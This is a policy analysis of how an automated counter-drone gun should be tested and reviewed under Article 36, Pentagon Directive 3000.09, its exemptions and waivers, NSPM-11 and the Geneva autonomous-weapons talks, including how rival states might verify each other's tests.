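The cuts and the memorandum are a risky combination, because approvers are to rely more on tests that other people ran while fewer independent experts are available to check those tests. The cuts came well before the memorandum, though, and even without them the office would not have examined every counter-drone gun, because it concentrates on major programmes. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) may also cover testing less than first planned. It began in April as a review of how the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems, but in June the inspector general changed its title and objective to focus on interoperability, which is whether the systems work together.

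The department could add independent testing without slowing the first approval. It could let urgent 90-day approvals go ahead and have outside testers examine a random sample before renewal. The testers would check the logs for near misses, run a few trials in conditions that the original tests left out, and recommend withdrawal if the results were bad. This would take more staff than the office now has.

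## What law, policy and diplomacy require

The base's commander cannot decide alone how much testing the gun needs. International law requires most governments to check that a new weapon is lawful, and armed forces have their own rules on testing and approval. The main rules set no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate, so the people who apply them must rely heavily on their own judgment. Some of these rules were also changing in 2026. The US president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to draft international rules.

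### The legal review of a new weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that protects civilians and other victims of war. Its Article 36 requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article, which gave the British campaign group its name, does not mention human control. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but Pentagon rules require a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

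Lawyers reviewing a rifle mainly need to know what its bullets do, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. The base's gun automates part of that decision, so its reviewers also need to know how predictably the gun and its crew distinguish drones from other aircraft. The trials described earlier could supply most of the data.

| Legal question | What the reviewer needs to know | Where the data come from |
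|---|---|---|
| Can the crew direct the gun at a particular military target? | How often the gun would fire on something else, in each condition | Team trials with planted errors, and months of silent operation |
| Can they limit its effects? | Where stray rounds and falling drones land | Live fire over an empty range |
| Can a commander judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive? | How many people are usually under the line of fire | Live-fire results combined with maps and flight records |
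| Can people call off an attack on the wrong target? | How often a veto arrives in time | Trials with the real eight-second clock |

The last question comes from Article 57 of the same treaty, which requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the crew's veto usually arrives too late, the base has both a legal and a technical problem.

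Because the treaty refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer could find the gun lawful in daylight over empty ground but unlawful at dusk when helicopters are due. The reviewer can make that distinction only if testers report a failure rate for each condition. The law does not set a maximum failure rate, so the reviewer still has to judge what rate is too high.

Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon counts as new. The usual advice, including from the Red Cross, is to review a weapon again if a change alters what it does or its effects. A new screen colour would not normally require a new review. Retrained recognition software would, because the gun may now pick different targets. Cutting the veto time from eight seconds to six should too, because it gives the crew less time to cancel an attack, even though the gun would fire exactly as before. Software that keeps learning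 in service is harder to handle, because its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to modify it. The reviewer could decide in advance how far that behaviour may drift from that of a frozen copy before a new review has to start.

The government that wants the weapon also conducts the review. The treaty does not oblige it to publish the result or run any particular test, and few of the more than 170 member states have publicly described their procedures. Time pressure can weaken a review further. The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 calls for American lawyers to finish within 10 days, although ExecutiveGov reports that the period starts only once they have the information they need. Ten days is long enough to read a good test report, but a lawyer who finds a gap in it will be under pressure to approve the weapon without the missing trials.

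### Two reviews under Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules and the Pentagon's definitions. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

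Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper saying that the appropriate level can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". This is reasonable, but it means testers need a separate pass mark for each function. For the gun, someone has to decide how much judgment the crew should exercise when switching it on, when checking a proposal and when stopping it.

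Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon has to pass two reviews by senior officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design gives people what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the displays, training and tactics allow it |
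| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct bad behaviour |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

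The second review comes closest to requiring a test of the whole human-machine team, because officials have to verify a demonstration instead of a design. But the directive does not define a demonstration. Testing forty ordinary crews with planted errors would count, but so might testing whether one rested crew vetoes an attack on a single obvious helicopter. Testing should also be "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which is sensible, but the directive does not quantify this. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no such thresholds itself.

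After a weapon's first operational test, changes to it need further testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The rules are stricter when a change affects the weapon's "operating states", meaning conditions such as waiting, tracking or having lost its link. For example, if an update adds a new transition straight from "link lost" to "firing", the director of operational testing may require a new test of the whole system.

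This protection relies on an office that Hegseth has already cut by about half. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

The directive also requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's principles and strategy for responsible AI. The division that helps teach staff about them was authorised in 2023 to hire ten people. According to KJZZ, it had filled three of those posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Four of the ten project officials in the GAO's survey said their projects' requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI tenets. Some of those projects were at an early stage, when requirements are much easier to fix.

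### Air defences that need no senior review

The senior officials would probably never review the base's gun. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The Pentagon has to document why the exemption applies before development and again before fielding, and the gun still has to pass its tests and legal review. Purely semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones are exempt too.

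There is a case for the exemption, because armed forces have used such defences for decades, incoming weapons leave little time, and three very senior people can't examine every gun. But it removes the highest level of scrutiny from weapons with known weaknesses. Most of the best-documented public evidence of crews losing control comes from the Patriot batteries and Aegis ships described earlier, which defended people against fast attacks in much the same way.

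The gun's exemption could also depend on its test results. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must be designed so that people can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. If trials show that ordinary crews usually fail to stop the gun within eight seconds, it is hard to argue that the design meets this requirement. The gun would then be an autonomous weapon without effective supervision and would need both senior reviews. If "designed" referred only to the intention and not the result, as a manufacturer could argue, any weapon with a stop button would qualify for the exemption, even if crews usually could not use the button in time.

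Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for other purposes without senior approval. Mounting the gun on a truck to protect soldiers in a convoy would probably stay within the exemption, even though it would make many of the earlier trials irrelevant, but letting the gun fire at people approaching the fence would fall outside it. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This list is useful to lawyers deciding when to repeat an Article 36 review, because a change in any of these things can make old test results misleading.

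### Who tests the team and who accepts the risk

The directive requires the armed service that develops a weapon to test it and to certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgment. The director of operational testing sets standards and evaluates whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met them. In December 2024 the Pentagon added manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The services' own operational test organisations do most of this work, using the kind of people who will operate the system.

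Those testers report on the risk but don't accept it. For safety hazards, the seriousness of the risk determines who accepts it, from the programme's manager up to the service's acquisition chief. Weapons that need senior review must also satisfy the three senior officials.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI published in November 2024, relies more on a named person. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it develops and uses AI. The policy covers military AI in general, including decision aids that the American directive leaves out.

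If a gun shot down a helicopter, an investigator could probably identify the responsible British officer faster than the responsible American one. The American system had a stronger central office to question a service's results, at least before the cuts. In either country, the person who accepts the risk could sign after seeing only the software's error rate. Both governments could prevent this by requiring the decision paper to state how often ordinary crews caught the machine's mistakes, and in which conditions.

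### Two kinds of waiver

The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 in cases of "urgent military need". On a plain reading, the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, but the senior reviewers no longer check whether this work was good enough.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces Directive 3000.09.

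At four helicopters a day, a gun could face 120 of them in those 30 days before anyone in Congress heard of the waiver. The law also doesn't require notice of individual exemptions, so the base's gun would not appear in these notices. Another law requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and a third requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 act extended the yearly report to cover legal reviews.

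The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon or sent one back for more tests.

The US Department of Homeland Security gave itself a much wider waiver power in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised Directive 139-08 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must coordinate with relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

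| | Pentagon, Directive 3000.09 | Homeland Security, Directive 139-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive | The deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official | The chief AI officer |
| What | The senior reviews | Any requirement of the directive, including a ban |
| Grounds | Urgent military need | Documented technical and operational reasons |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days | None in the directive, according to a critic |
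| End date | The notice gives an expected duration | None in the directive, according to the same critic |

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He also objected that the privacy and civil rights offices could not independently review a waiver. Homeland Security could fairly answer that a policy written for hundreds of uses needs some flexibility, and that higher law still applies. But the Pentagon's version shows that flexibility doesn't require secrecy or an open-ended waiver.

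The revision also changed when the department must have a human oversee its AI. The old directive required this for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new one requires it for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The department still may not rely on AI output alone to make an arrest.

Whether an output is a principal basis for a decision depends partly on how people respond to it, which a test could help establish. Suppose software flags travellers for a search and an officer makes the final choice. Officially, the software is only one of several sources. If officers given deliberately wrong flags still search 90 per cent of those travellers, but search only 5 per cent of similar travellers without a flag, the output is plainly the main reason for the search. A department that never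 runs this test can classify the software as low-impact and skip the oversight.

### NSPM-11 and the unpublished revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires rigorous testing and AI that people can control. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

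The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the directive's definition of supervision in one respect, because it does not say how soon operators must be able to act. A crew that switched its gun off only after seeing it shoot down a helicopter would meet the memorandum's definition. If the revised directive adopted this definition without a time limit, a veto that came too late to prevent harm could satisfy it.

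Another section of the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods may be classified. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but they would have been more useful to weapons testers before the Pentagon rewrote the rules that the tests serve.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also raised a danger that ordinary reliability tests can miss. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

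For the base's gun, this would mean an enemy who jams a local helicopter's identification signal, hoping the gun will shoot it down. Teams playing the enemy usually try to get a drone past the gun, but they would also need to try to make the gun hit a friendly aircraft.

In his letter, Gallego asked six questions, including about friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* about a week after sending it.

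Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told the same outlet that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities under it. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input, and the judgment it requires can come before launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. The official may have been describing current practice, which can change without any change to the directive.

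According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. In the new version, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include such guidelines.

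No text of a revised Directive 3000.09 has appeared in news coverage up to 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the revision as still pending in the last week before the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that at the end of November the Pentagon set a timetable for a planned command for autonomous warfare. The command is to reach initial operational capability, a basic ability to do its job, by 1 October 2027. Her account of the memo does not mention the directive. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If so, the law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days. The 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read, so they do not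 know what a new one would require of testers.

The revision could also extend the rules to software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring some decision aids under the directive's testing rules. This makes sense for software whose recommendations officers usually accept, but a definition that included every map and database would overwhelm the testers.

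Some senators want to put the requirements into law so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. Liang describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would make the senior reviews and testing criteria law, and require weapons to let operators intervene and to record how they selected targets. A central register would list failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version covers many of the same subjects but leaves more to the Pentagon.

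The register may be the most useful part for testers, since the public inquiries into Patriot and Aegis lacked data on near misses. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put human decision-making on the use of force into law. His trust is reasonable where a fault would kill the weapon's own users, but less reassuring where it would mainly harm civilians elsewhere.

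### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding and don't specify any test methods.

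A group of government experts then worked on more detailed rules. In a report of 4 September 2026, they agreed by consensus on what Human Rights Watch (2026) calls "elements for an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. During the talks, the group had moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither Human Rights Watch nor the press accounts of the conference quote the final report on control or testing, so they do not show whether the elements would require states to test operators and weapons together.

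The convention's members met at their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and instead gave the experts another two years. Anews reports that during 2027 and 2028 they are to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to these weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

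Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention.

The new mandate requires the experts to produce an instrument, not just hold more talks. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty during the conference, but their support was not enough.

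### For and against binding rules

States and campaigners who want a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were written for people making decisions, and that armed forces are adopting autonomous weapons faster than states are agreeing on limits. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A treaty could also require countries that never joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, to test these weapons, and could specify testing methods, which Article 36 of the protocol does not.

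The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, makes a similar proposal. According to Anews, it wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict others. It said the conference had missed an opportunity, and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states backed in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

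The base's gun targets drones, so the second ban would not affect it. It is harder to say whether the gun is "unpredictable". After clean trials at noon, it may count as predictable at noon but not in snow. A workable ban would have to apply to a weapon in stated conditions rather than to the weapon as such. Negotiators would also have to decide how much evidence makes a weapon predictable enough, because otherwise every government will certify its own weapons as predictable.

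The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the United States argued that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians, so a broad ban could lead to more deaths. It has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life but is not enforceable.

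Russia has argued in Geneva for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Other sceptics object on practical grounds that binding rules would restrict the states that obey them but not enemies that ignore them.

Tests could settle the American claim about accuracy for a particular weapon. Testers would compare the gun with the defences it replaces, in the same traffic, and count the wrong engagements by each. Governments that rely on this claim have published very few such comparisons. If they have good results, releasing some would help their case more than repeating that the technology has potential. Supporters of a ban would then have to explain why they would forbid a weapon that fair trials indicated would kill fewer civilians. Some would answer that a machine should never choose to kill a person, whatever the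 results, and trials cannot refute that objection.

Russia's position that each state should decide for itself what control requires is the hardest to reconcile with a meaningful standard, because the same weapon can then meet the rule in one army and break it in another. Russia is right that these weapons have never been outside the law, since existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks. But courts usually apply that law after people have died, and a duty to test would apply before then.

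Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. It still changed what many armies bought, though several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 that they were leaving because they felt threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could face similar withdrawals.

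### Could rivals check each other's tests?

If the 2028 instrument required every member to test human-machine teams in realistic conditions before fielding a weapon, compliance would be hard to verify. Arms control inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but a test leaves little to inspect except a file written by the state that ran it, which has an interest in making the results look good.

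Rival states could exchange test reports, but they would probably send only summaries with the useful parts removed, because an honest report would list the conditions in which the weapon fails, and an enemy wants to know those. Even the three allied governments behind the TORVICE trial published almost nothing about the weaknesses they found. A dishonest state could also invent its results.

Inviting observers would be better. They could watch ordinary crews work under real time limits and see whether the gun stops when its link fails. But the host would choose the crews and scenarios, and could install different software afterwards. Changing one setting might be enough to make the gun fire by default instead of needing approval.

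Cryptographic hashes could solve part of this problem. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of software, and practically any change to the software produces a different code. A state could hand over the hash of the version it tested, and inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the software on weapons in service, without learning how the software works. If the inspectors could trust the device that read the software, a match would show that the fielded version was the tested one, but not that the tests were adequate. Few armies would let a rival's inspectors near their air defences in a crisis, and in a war they may change the software every week.

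A testing duty has one advantage over a limit on numbers, which is that self-interest would lead armies to comply with part of it even without inspection. An army can gain from secretly building extra missiles, but if it secretly skips its tests, it may shoot down its own helicopters. Self-interest would do much less to protect civilians on the other side, because their deaths do the army little harm. A government under attack may also decide that speed justifies the risk to its own soldiers.

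States have accepted unverified duties before, with mixed results. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret programme. For autonomous weapons, negotiators might do better to combine a testing duty that rivals mostly take on trust with limits whose violation outsiders can see, such as a ban on leaving a weapon to search a city for hours. They could also require weapons to keep protected records of every proposal, veto and shot. After a disputed attack, a neutral investigator could then ask for the records of that one engagement, which would reveal far less about the weapon than its complete test file. A state could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly and while facing questions about specific deaths.
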